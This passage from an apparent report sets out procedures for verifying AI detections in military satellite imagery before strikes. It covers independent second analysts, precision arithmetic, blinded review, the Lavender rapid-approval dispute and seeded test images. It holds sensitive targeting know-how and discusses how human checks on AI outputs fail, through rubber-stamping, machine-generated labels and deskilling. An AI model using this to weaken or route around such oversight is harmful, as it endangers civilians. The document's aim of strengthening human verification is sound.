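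Analysts could also be required to write down what they can see that supports a detection before accepting it. There is even less evidence for this than for showing alternatives, but a colleague could at least check a specific reason, such as "four axles and a launch rail", against the image. "Consistent with a military vehicle" would be too vague to check. At 30 seconds each, writing reasons for all 1,018 detections would take about eight and a half hours, while writing them for only the 50 worth pursuing would take 25 minutes.

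If analysts must justify each decision in writing, busy ones may be pasting the same sentence into every box within a week. Writing a justification can also commit people to a label they only half believed, so it helps to also ask what they would expect to see if the label were wrong. The worst design is to require a reason only from analysts who disagree with the detector. Rejecting a label then takes half a minute instead of the one click needed to accept it, which pushes tired analysts towards accepting whatever the image shows.

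## Verifying a detection before anyone acts on it

Suppose the analyst in the main example reviews all 1,018 detections, accepting 95 per cent of the real threats and only 5 per cent of the false alarms. The accepted detections then include about 17 real threats and 50 harmless objects. Precision has risen from 1.8 to about 25 per cent, but about three out of four accepted detections are still wrong.

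### What a second check adds

If another analyst checks those 67 detections independently and does equally well, about 16 real threats and 2.5 false ones remain on average. Precision is then about 87 per cent, below the 98 per cent threshold for a strike that could kill a family. Each independent check of this quality multiplies the odds that a remaining detection is real by 19, because the analyst is 19 times as likely to accept a real threat as a false one (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

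| Checks after the detector | Real threats left, of 20 | False detections left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% | 90% |
| One analyst | 17.1 | 50 | 25% | 86% |
| Two analysts, the second repeating the first verdict | 17.1 | 50 | 25% | 86% |
| Two independent checks | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% | 81% |
| Three independent checks | 15.4 | 0.1 | 99% | 77% |
| Two independent checks, higher threshold | 12.6 | 0.25 | 98% | 63% |

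A second analyst who merely repeats the first analyst's verdict adds no verification, but the second signature on the file may lead a commander to think the finding is much more reliable than it is.

Analysts also reject some real threats when they check detections. After two independent checks, total recall falls to 81 per cent, because the detector missed two of the 20 threats and the analysts rejected about two more. A rejected launcher should therefore stay on a watch list for a while. Three checks at the lower threshold give higher precision and recall than two at the higher one, but they take the first analyst 17 hours a week instead of about two.

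The second check is probably harder than assumed here, because the detector has already flagged the 50 remaining harmless objects and a trained person has accepted them. If ten of them are decoys that would fool anyone looking at a photograph, the second analyst accepts all ten and two of the other 40, and precision is about 58 per cent instead of 87. A better analyst wouldn't help much because the photograph itself is misleading, so exposing the decoys takes a different kind of evidence.

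### The procedure

The eight steps below include up to three checks: the first analyst's examination (steps 1 to 4), a comparison with another source (step 5) and a second analyst's review (step 7). The full procedure suits a detection that could end up on a target list. A fire service might need only the first two steps and a phone call to the farmer.

If the analyst stops verifying a detection, nobody may nominate the object as a target. A drone can still watch it, and the analyst can resume if new evidence arrives.

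| Step | What failure looks like | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the image's date and place | The analyst mistakes the delivery date for the date of the picture, or studies the warehouse next door | Nobody can establish when and where the sensor took the picture |
| 2. Examine the unmarked image | The analyst looks only at the spot where the box was | The picture is too poor to show this kind of object |
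| 3. Name the object and the best innocent explanation | The explanation is one that nobody would believe | No obtainable evidence could separate the two |
| 4. Establish what people use the place for now | The analyst copies the use from an old database entry | The use may have changed since the newest evidence of it |
| 5. Seek an independent check from another sensor, time or source | Both sources go back to the same observation | No independent source is available |
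| 6. Consult records of protected civilian sites | The search covers one old list, or only the exact coordinates | Any record matches, until a lawyer and the commander have resolved it |
| 7. Have a second analyst try to refute the finding | A colleague who knows the verdict agrees within seconds | The innocent explanation survives |
| 8. Record confidence, gaps and an expiry date | The file contains "high confidence" and no reason | The finding expires before anyone acts; start again |

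If steps 4 to 8 take 45 minutes per detection, the 67 detections that the first analyst accepts each week require about 50 hours of work. Most of the 67 are harmless, so stopping early saves much of that time.

### The date, the place and the unmarked image

An image has several dates, including when the sensor took it, when it reached the analyst and when the detector processed it. Only the first shows when the truck was there. A background map can also combine pictures from different months, so the truck and the warehouse beside it may never have been there together. (Stale imagery is a central issue in the Minab strike, which a later section examines.)

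The analyst can quickly check the recorded time against the shadows in the image. If the file gives the time as 9.40 in the morning, shadows should point roughly west. If they point east, either the time is wrong or someone has rotated the picture. The analyst can check the location by matching a road junction and two or three buildings against a map, because coordinates that are 60 metres out may point to a different compound.

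The analyst examines the picture only after that, without the detector's box or label. There is only weak evidence that this order prevents anchoring, as discussed in the previous section, but forensic science offers another reason to try it.

In March 2004 the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found after the Madrid train bombings. Mayfield spent 14 days in custody, but the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) lists circular reasoning among the main causes of the error. The examiner had used features in Mayfield's clear print to reinterpret the unclear one from Madrid. FBI examiners must now finish and document their analysis of a crime-scene print before they look at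 any suspect's print.

*Biased and Biasing* calls this method linear sequential unmasking and recommends starting with the evidence itself, before the suspect or theory. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* recommends that experts begin with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For the truck, the bare image would come first, then earlier pictures of the warehouse, with the label "military truck" near the end.

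The method has limits. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, experts judged whether single gunshot deaths were suicides, homicides or accidents. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the surrounding story, whether they received the autopsy findings or the story first. Similarly, an analyst who hears that a missile unit is hiding in the valley may interpret an ambiguous truck as part of that unit. This is another reason to keep the written first reading described in the previous section.

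The Mayfield case also shows why a close resemblance can mislead. Forensic Resources, a reference site for lawyers, summarises the original inquiry's warning that searching an enormous fingerprint database can produce a confusingly similar print from the wrong person. A detector that searches 100,000 objects creates a similar risk, because the harmless objects it marks are the ones that look most like threats. A close resemblance to a launcher is therefore weaker evidence when a detector has picked out the object than when a patrol happened to pass it.

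### The best innocent explanation

The analyst next describes the object in plain words, such as "four-axle truck with a covered load", and writes down the most likely harmless reason for it to be there, in this case a delivery to the warehouse.

An observation helps identify a vehicle only if it is more common under one explanation than the other. Suppose 80 per cent of military trucks in the district have a tarpaulin, and so do 40 per cent of civilian lorries. Seeing a tarpaulin only doubles the odds that the truck is military, from 1:56 to 1:28. A file can list six features "consistent with a military truck" and still contain almost no evidence that the truck is military, if delivery lorries have those features almost as often.

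In 2002, American analysts based a series of conclusions about Iraq on one doubtful identification, without passing the doubt on. They saw a distinctive type of tanker truck at military depots. Iraq had used such trucks to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so the analysts inferred that it was moving them again, and from this that it had restarted production. But tanker trucks also carry water and fight fires. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the most suspicious sites and found only ordinary maintenance and supply work.

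For the truck beside the warehouse, useful evidence would include a delivery schedule, a sighting of soldiers unloading the truck, or a sighting of the same truck at a known barracks the day before. If the analyst can't get such evidence, they should report "truck, purpose unknown".

### What people use the place for now

An analyst who has identified a military truck beside a warehouse still has to find out what the warehouse is used for. The truck may be parked outside a food depot, and a building that was a barracks last year may now house displaced families. The analyst needs recent pictures from different hours and days, because a school can look abandoned at night or on a weekend.

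Stored images can help verify a detection. If they show the same truck arriving at eight every weekday for a month and leaving an hour later, that strongly suggests a delivery round. In the Council on Foreign Relations' public conversation *Transforming Terrain*, Whitworth says that most of NGA's discoveries come well after a sensor has taken the picture, when analysts return to the archive because of a hint from another source.

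Comparisons over time can also mislead. In Iraq, the number of suspicious trucks seemed to grow in the spring of 2002, but the United States had also begun photographing more of the places where such trucks were. Analysts should therefore compare trucks per picture rather than per month. At a site that nobody had photographed before, they can't say whether activity has increased.

### Another sensor, time or source

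A second source is independent only if it could be right when the image is misleading. Radar might expose an inflatable decoy that looks real in a photograph, unless the enemy has fitted it with metal reflectors. A second photograph taken an hour later can correct an error caused by a shadow, but not one caused by convincing paint, and it is an even weaker check if the same detector analyzes it.

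Human sources can share an origin too. An informant may be repeating a rumour that began when people saw the drone overhead. A database entry for a "suspected military site" may come from last week's unverified detection. To find such overlaps, the analyst traces each report back to the person or sensor that first observed something, and counts reports with the same origin as one source.

Whitworth wants future models to combine images with text and "signatures", by which he seems to mean measurements other than pictures. This could strengthen checks, but only if the analyst can still see each source separately. A combined score of 95 per cent could come from three independent observations or from one observation copied into three databases.

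Moving targets leave the least time for verification. Whitworth, who ran the targeting of movable objects for US Central Command during the 2003 Iraq war, calls that work one of the hardest things he has ever done. When a second sensor provides an image of a truck, the analyst must also establish that it is the same truck the first sensor detected. Otherwise, a picture of one truck at a warehouse and a radar image of another on the road can be mistaken for confirmation.

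### Records of protected sites

Armed forces keep lists of hospitals, schools, places of worship, aid offices and other sites that they must not strike or that need special care. A search of these lists should cover everywhere the weapon's effects could reach, because a strike on a truck could also hit a clinic across the road.

Finding no record of a building is only weak evidence that it is unprotected. Suppose 5 per cent of buildings like the warehouse are shelters or other protected sites, and the lists include 80 per cent of those. A building that appears on no list still has about a 1 per cent chance of being protected, which is half of the 2 per cent error that the strictest bar allows. In a district where families have recently fled their homes, the lists will miss many more shelters, so someone should ask aid agencies or people nearby, if that is possible without revealing the target.

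This search takes seconds, so software can also run it at the start and suspend the nomination if anything matches. The analyst still repeats it at step 6, when the object's exact position and the surrounding buildings are known.

### A second analyst who tries to refute the finding

The second analyst judges the images without knowing what anyone else concluded, then reads the file and looks for the strongest reason to think the finding is wrong. The independent judgment has to come first because the analyst must learn what the finding is before trying to refute it.

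Breast screening provides some of the best evidence on hiding the first reader's verdict from the second. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms had each been read by two people. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6 per cent of the time if the first verdict was hidden and 33.0 per cent if it was visible. Seeing the verdict seems to have removed about one in seven disagreements. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, hiding the verdict made almost no difference.

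If one in seven of the second analyst's verdicts in the main example were copied from the first analyst, about 16 real threats and nine false ones would remain after the second check. Precision would be about 64 per cent instead of 87. Even this little copying lowers precision sharply because the second check is valuable mainly for removing the first analyst's mistakes.

However, Cooper and colleagues did not randomise whether the second reader could see the first reader's verdict. Where the verdict was hidden, the first readers also recalled slightly fewer women, though they had no earlier verdict to copy, so the screening centres must have differed in other ways. Precision was 22.1 per cent with the verdict hidden and 20.6 per cent with it visible, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ.

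Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call verification by someone who knows the first verdict "worse than ineffective" because it looks like independent agreement. They cite the only study of how such verification affects firearms examinations, in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know the first conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study shows that examiners tend to conform to a verdict they know, but not that hiding it makes them more accurate.

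The Mayfield inquiry is more cautious about the role of conformity. Other FBI examiners had verified the identification, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that bias among them "did not clearly contribute" to the error. It still recommended changes because the risk of such bias was obvious. It also describes an FBI experiment in which other participants independently examined the same prints and caught every false identification and most of the false exclusions. This supports having people check a result without knowing the first verdict, though the evidence comes from a test rather than casework.

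The wording of a supervisor's request can also suggest the answer. Scurich and Albright give the example of a computer system for matching cartridge cases, whose output includes an instruction that a trained examiner must confirm the lead. It is better to ask "What is the vehicle at this location?" than to write "Please confirm the launcher". Neutral wording works best together with the harmless pictures that the previous section suggested mixing into a colleague's queue. After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory announced a similar measure using decoy pairs of prints that did not match, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General.

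The person chosen to verify a detection should be free to disagree with it. A junior analyst is unlikely to contradict the head of the section, and a colleague who wrote last month's report on the warehouse has a reason to defend that report. Someone from another team is better, even if they know the district less well.

### When time runs out

A detection shouldn't move up in status just because time has run out. If the analyst has completed only step 4, the truck remains an unconfirmed detection and the default is to keep watching it. The legal duty to verify depends on what is feasible, so a commander may sometimes act on less verification, but the file should list the missing steps.

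After two independent checks, the chance of a real threat is 87 per cent. Under the earlier rule for deciding whether to wait, if a mistaken strike does 50 times as much harm as a correct one does good, striking without another reliable check is not justified, however likely the target is to be lost. If the harm and the benefit are equal, as they might be for an isolated vehicle in open desert, it is better to strike at once when the chance of losing the target during the check is above about 15 per cent.

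Confirming the date and place, searching the protected-site records and asking a colleague "What is this?" can together take two or three minutes, much less than other steps. A unit should decide in advance which steps to keep when time is short. Otherwise, people under pressure will probably drop the step most likely to produce an unwelcome answer.

Mortar fire from behind the warehouse is strong evidence that there is a threat nearby, but not that this truck is the source. Soldiers under fire may be able to take cover or move while someone looks at the truck again.

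### When sources conflict

Suppose the photograph shows a launcher and a radar image shows an empty yard. Both may be right if the radar image was taken an hour later, so the analyst should compare times and coordinates before deciding which source to trust.

If two analysts really do disagree about a detection, treating it as fifty-fifty is usually wrong. In the main example, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 19 and an equally reliable rejection divides them by 19, so a detection that one analyst accepts and another rejects returns to its starting probability of 1.8 per cent. An officer who assumes 50 per cent overestimates the chance of a real threat nearly thirtyfold.

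One remedy is to add a third analyst. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes the European standard, in which two readers examine each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In the main example, about 48 of the 67 detections would go to the third analyst, and on average fewer than one of those would be real. If the third analyst were as reliable as the others, about 17 real threats and five false ones would remain in total. Precision would be 78 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if both of the first two analysts had to agree.

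Keeping every detection that either analyst accepts catches the most threats. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms read under such a rule. The second reader recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. If both analysts reviewed all 1,018 detections, this rule would keep nearly all 18 real threats and about 98 false detections, a precision of 16 per cent. That is good enough for sending a drone but far too low for a strike, where an unresolved disagreement should stop the process.

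Neither rank nor a deadline should settle whether a detection is correct. In April 2004, before Mayfield's arrest, the Spanish police told the FBI that his print did not match. The FBI did not re-examine its identification, and the error stood until the Spanish identified Daoud. An outside team that disagrees may be the only genuinely independent check in the process.

### Writing down how likely it is

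Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the American rules for expressing uncertainty. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons was among the intelligence estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well reports express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007.

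The directive links seven terms to ranges of probability. The table shows where detections from the main example would fall.

| Term | Probability | Detection in the main example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Detector alone, lower threshold (1.8%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Detector alone, higher threshold (12%) |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | One analyst (25%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | None |
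| Likely | 55–80% | Second analyst copies one verdict in seven (64%) |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Two independent checks (87%) |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Two independent checks, higher threshold (98%) |

These words are too broad for a decision with a 98 per cent threshold. "Almost certain" covers both 95 per cent, which is below the threshold, and 99 per cent, which is above it. Strikes at 95 per cent would hit five times as many wrong targets as the same number of strikes at 99 per cent. A report that might support a strike should therefore give the number as well as the term.

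A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, objects that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. The writer, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says very few used the directive's scale. The objection is strong for questions such as whether a government will start a war, but weaker for detections, because a supervisor can measure how often analysts are right about similar ones. Without that measurement, a range such as "60 to 90 per cent" reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

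The directive also distinguishes likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, or low confidence in an 87 per cent likelihood that a truck is military because the estimate depends on one informant. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. The detector's confidence score is a third quantity and doesn't belong in the likelihood sentence or the confidence sentence unless somebody has calibrated it for the current conditions.

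The directive also asks analysts to describe the age and quality of their sources, possible deception, gaps, assumptions, alternative explanations and evidence that would change their judgement. A report on the truck could cover most of this briefly:

> A truck stood beside the warehouse at 09.40 local time on 14 June. It is very likely a military truck (about 87 per cent). Confidence in this estimate is low because it assumes two analysts made their errors independently. Nobody has seen the load or the driver. The best innocent explanation is a delivery to the warehouse. A matching delivery record would make that explanation much more likely. This finding expires at 09.50, or earlier if the truck moves.

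The expiry time can be short. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that the truck leaves and a similar one takes its place. A finding that started at 99.2 per cent after three independent checks falls below 98 per cent in about seven minutes. The finding about the warehouse might last for days, so it needs its own expiry time. Whoever orders the strike can then renew only the part that has expired, usually by looking at the truck again.

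Whitworth gave a similar explanation of positive identification to a Council on Foreign Relations audience. He said it means telling the decision-maker how confident NGA is that it is distinguishing a target from a non-combatant. On that description, the commander still has to weigh that confidence against the harm a mistake would do, even after a positive identification.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

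Some of NGA's products now reach readers without any of these human checks. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency puts a border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Whitworth said that the readers, who included combat commanders, the defence secretary and the president, needed to know a product was machine-generated so that they could assess it and perhaps ask more questions.

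A small table in the label shows whether a machine analysed the image or sent out the product, and software fills it in from the product's own data. This helps readers distinguish a report that a person wrote and a computer distributed from one that nobody has read. An NGA spokesperson could not release the template or its full wording, so the label may contain more than Whitworth described.

A commander who sees the label "machine-generated" knows that nobody has done steps 1 to 8 and can ask for them. But the label doesn't show how likely the product is to be wrong. A machine's count of ships in a harbour may be better than a tired person's, while a lone detection at the lower threshold in the main example has a 1.8 per cent chance of being real, yet both could have the same border. The label also can't show whether the warehouse has become a shelter, or whether three labelled products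 all come from one picture.

The missing label on other products may be more misleading, because readers may treat the border as a warning and assume that a product without one has been approved. If an analyst can remove the border with one click, a commander can't distinguish a detection that someone accepted in two seconds from one that someone seriously tried to refute and couldn't. Even with a careful analyst, precision after one check is only 25 per cent.

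Under the permissions table earlier in the report, software can't issue a report alone. NGA's practice is looser, which may be reasonable for routine products because there is too much data for people to read it all first. In Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, the agency's current director, promises that people will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". Whitworth named targeting, warning and the safety of navigation as areas where a person may need to double-check. A force could make this a firm rule that no product with the label may support a target nomination until a named analyst has completed the procedure.

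The label would be more useful if it included the detector's measured precision in similar conditions, the date of the image and the model's accreditation level. Whitworth said the first level of NGA's accreditation scheme covers documents and staff training, the second covers the training data, and only the third involves examining the model's outputs. A commander who sees "accredited" without the level could easily assume that someone had tested the model's outputs.

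A detection may also lose its border and label when a staff officer copies it onto a briefing slide or types its coordinates into a target list. The target list therefore needs required fields for the name of the analyst who verified the object and the time when that finding expires.

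## Keeping analysts attentive and testing whether their check works

The precision figures for one, two and three checks are calculated for an analyst who accepts 95 per cent of real threats and only 5 per cent of false alarms. An analyst might manage that when rested and not busy, but will probably do worse at the end of a night shift or after a year of using the software.

### Long watches and rare targets

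In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes how, before Maven, five people stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, and press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26 per cent in the second. After that, their performance changed little.

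Real image reading doesn't always follow this pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with more than a million mammograms in England. They reversed the order of each batch for the second reader so that the two readers would tire at different points. This did not change the number of cancers found, and detection did not fall as a batch went on. Readers there can usually pause when they like, which may be part of the reason.

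Rare targets are a harder problem. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses were keypress errors, because people who press "no" hundreds of times start pressing it too soon. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted with harder pictures, but an undo button is still an easy precaution.

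Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an American hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of those cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half the women had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

In the main example, 18 of the 1,018 detections in the analyst's queue are real, or 1.8 per cent. People who seldom see a target become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more real targets but also accept fewer false alarms. Suppose the analyst missed 30 per cent of the real detections and accepted 2 per cent of the false alarms instead of 5. The analyst would then confirm about 13 real detections instead of 17, but precision after the check would rise from 25 to about 39 per cent. A supervisor who looked only at precision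 would conclude that the analyst had improved.

### When the queue grows

Suppose drones cover the region so often that the 1,018 detections arrive every day instead of every week. Three analysts working consecutive eight-hour shifts would have 86,400 seconds a day, or about 85 seconds per detection, with no time set aside for meals, breaks or shift handovers.

If analysts spend ten minutes of every half-hour away from the screen, the time available for each detection falls to 57 seconds. If a review takes a minute, they complete 960 a day and leave 58 detections unreviewed. After a week about 400 are waiting, and a new one waits roughly ten hours, by which time a detected truck may have left.

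Delays begin well before analysts reach full capacity, because detections arrive in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is the length of one review multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the analyst is busy. With one-minute reviews, the average wait is four minutes if the analyst is busy 80 per cent of the time and 19 minutes at 95 per cent. Spare time keeps the queue short, so a manager who fills an analyst's one idle minute in five with more work will lengthen the wait.

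The later steps of verification need far more people than the first review because their workload rises from 50 hours a week to 50 hours a day. Adding 17 hours of first reviews brings the daily total to 67 hours. This unit has three eight-hour shifts and would need at least nine to cover that work.

Analysts may keep up by working faster. Evidence of the effect comes from airports, where X-ray machines regularly show screeners fictional weapons and record their answers. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of these records and found that screeners detected fewer of the weapons on long shifts with many bags. On those shifts, detection began to fall within the first ten minutes. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) had 22 screeners work for up to an hour at a time instead of the usual 20 minutes. Detection held steady when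 the flow of bags was light or average, but when it was heavy, the screeners sped up over the hour and found fewer weapons.

### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described agreeing with Maven "in a rapid staccato". GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes him as an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round to the software, and then clicked "accept" with little idea of why it had marked each target. Experience can produce this habit, since someone who checks fifty detections and finds them all correct has good reason to look less hard at the next one.

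The pressure to accept quickly has grown since then. According to GZERO Media, Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Unless the staff grew too, each target would get a fifth of the attention. People also have fewer chances to notice a mistake. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's developers counted six points in a decision where a person was involved. The software replaced the person at three of them, and at another the person only supervised. Her reporting dates from 2023 and 2024, so people may be involved at fewer points now.

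### The dispute over 20-second reviews

The best-known claim about hurried checks concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that works with data about people instead of aerial images. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call reported that Lavender had marked 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers approved its suggestions almost automatically. In the summary that Longreads (2024) carries, a single source said that they would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. A later article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes this practice to "intelligence officers" in general and adds that they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

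If both figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must examine every target independently. It also denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. In a longer account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) adds that an authorised officer must approve each target an analyst identifies and that nobody may rely on Lavender alone. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews, and suggests that the IDF described how the process should work while the sources described what happened in the first weeks.

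According to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald, analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a suggestion from Lavender or a related system called Gospel. At the start of the war, the army cut the number of pieces of human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues sometimes attacked people without any confirmation, and another person said that at times they only had to confirm that the target was male. Three people told the Post that Lavender scores each person on how likely they are to be a militant, which seems to conflict with the IDF's denial.

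Kahn and colleagues cite the Post's investigation and call the early reports of decisions made within seconds "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The investigation suggests that 20 seconds was not the general rule, but it supports the more serious allegation that some people approved targets without any real check.

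The pace of the bombing doesn't settle the matter either. Elliott calculates from Israeli announcements that the air force struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours, and he doubts that the lawyers on duty, perhaps ten, could have reviewed them properly. Ten lawyers would have had nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short but far longer than 20 seconds. The Post reports that the "target factory" had a staff of about 300. If a third of them were on duty at any time, they had almost three person-hours per target, though not all of them were vetting and some targets were already on file. In a comment under Elliott's article, a former military lawyer says that not every target needs a lawyer's review and warns against treating claims from unnamed sources as established fact.

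*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems. They could settle much of the question with a log of how long each file was open and which sources the analyst consulted. Manson told Hendrix that the American military should disclose the same information about its own decisions. The military may already have this information, since people have told Manson that Maven's software tags every piece of data so that others can trace it.

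### Skill that fades

An analyst who has plenty of time may still have forgotten how to search without the boxes. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced software for marking growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, about a fifth less often.

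The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, so other differences could explain some of the drop. The clinics also became busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with AI, and doctors find less when they are tired. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Still, three months is a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations to get measurably worse.

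Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that pathologists face the same danger. As software takes over routine slides, they see fewer cells themselves and may lose the skill they need to tell when it is wrong. Gitau offers no data, but a study of airline pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble recognising that an instrument had failed and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. If imagery analysts are similar, they will still recognise a launcher when they look straight at one, but they may be worse at deciding where to look or noticing that the detector has stopped working over snow.

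### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five remedies, with costs for the busy version of the main example.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the queue by raising the threshold | Too little time, and targets that are too rare | The detector misses six threats a day instead of two | Airport records link heavy loads to missed weapons |
| Rotate analysts every 20 minutes | Falling attention | Up to a third of their screen time | Mixed; it seems to matter most when the load is heavy |
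| Practise without the software | Fading skill | Perhaps two hours a week per analyst | Researchers have measured the loss better than the cure |
| Protect dissent | Doubts that never reach a commander | Some delayed decisions | Mostly testimony, and practice in aviation |
| Seed test images | Rare targets, and a check nobody has measured | About 50 minutes a day for 50 images | Good for measurement; laboratory evidence for training |

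Limiting the queue loses fewer real threats than it appears to. At the higher threshold, about 114 detections arrive each day, and analysts could spend more than eight minutes on each, even with breaks. Fourteen are real threats, or 12 per cent of the queue, compared with 1.8 per cent at the lower threshold. If analysts missed rare targets as often as Wolfe's volunteers, they would find about 12 of the 14, compared with 13 of the 18 at the lower threshold. The unit would miss about one more threat a day but have nearly nine-tenths fewer detections to review. Wolfe's volunteers were looking for tools, so the exact figures mean little for analysts, but a detection that nobody examines properly adds less than the detector's recall suggests.

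Rotation is easiest to staff if analysts change tasks instead of resting. After 20 minutes of checking detections, an analyst could spend ten minutes searching unmarked images or reviewing a colleague's findings. Analysts can also use some of this time to practise searching old images without the AI, as long as somebody scores their work and shows them the answers, because practice without feedback mostly builds confidence rather than skill.

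Telling people to speak up isn't enough to protect dissent. Low-level analysts in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence division, could once bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior officers told the Post that the emphasis on technology had eroded this "culture of warning". In their account, an experienced analyst who had obtained Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel couldn't get a meeting with the unit's top commanders before the attack of October 2023. The officers were speaking after a disaster, and commanders ignored warnings long before AI, so the technology may be only partly to blame.

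A workable rule would let any analyst suspend a target nomination with one click and require someone outside the unit to lift the suspension. Rejected detections shouldn't count against an analyst's output. Analysts who admit mistakes could get protection like that given to American pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty if they report their own unintentional violations to a NASA-run system within ten days. A supervisor can test whether analysts use the suspension rule by circulating a practice file with an obvious flaw and a senior officer's approval.

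### Seeded test images

Airports call their version threat image projection. The software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. After the screener answers, a message reveals that the weapon wasn't really in the bag. Over months, the records show how many weapons each screener finds, and at what hour and pace. These records made the studies of busy shifts above possible.

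Seeding might also improve performance by making targets less rare. A supervisor would have to add about 93 known threats a day to raise the share of real threats in the busy queue from 1.8 to 10 per cent, and reviewing them would take an hour and a half. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found a quicker method in the laboratory. Several attempts to counter the rare-target effect failed, but short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback kept people's misses down when targets became rare again. Analysts could start a shift by practising on 40 known images, half of them with a threat. However, people who expect more threats also accept more false alarms, so a supervisor has to monitor both misses and false alarms.

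Imagery analysts need a wider mix of test images than airport screeners do. Known threats show how often analysts reject a real threat, and known false detections show how often they accept a harmless object. Images with a threat that the detector left unmarked show whether analysts still search outside the boxes it draws. Good material includes old pictures of sites that someone later visited, and pictures of a force's own vehicles on exercise. Pasting a launcher into a photograph is easier, but analysts may learn to recognise the pasted edges.

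The test images must also be about as hard as the real ones. If every false detection in the test is an obvious shadow, analysts will do well on the test but may still accept every delivery lorry that resembles a military truck.

A test image that shows a fictional launcher at real coordinates is dangerous because it could end up in a report or on a target list. A hidden mark in the file should block this, and the system should tell analysts that an image was a test as soon as they answer. Analysts should know that tests happen, but not when.

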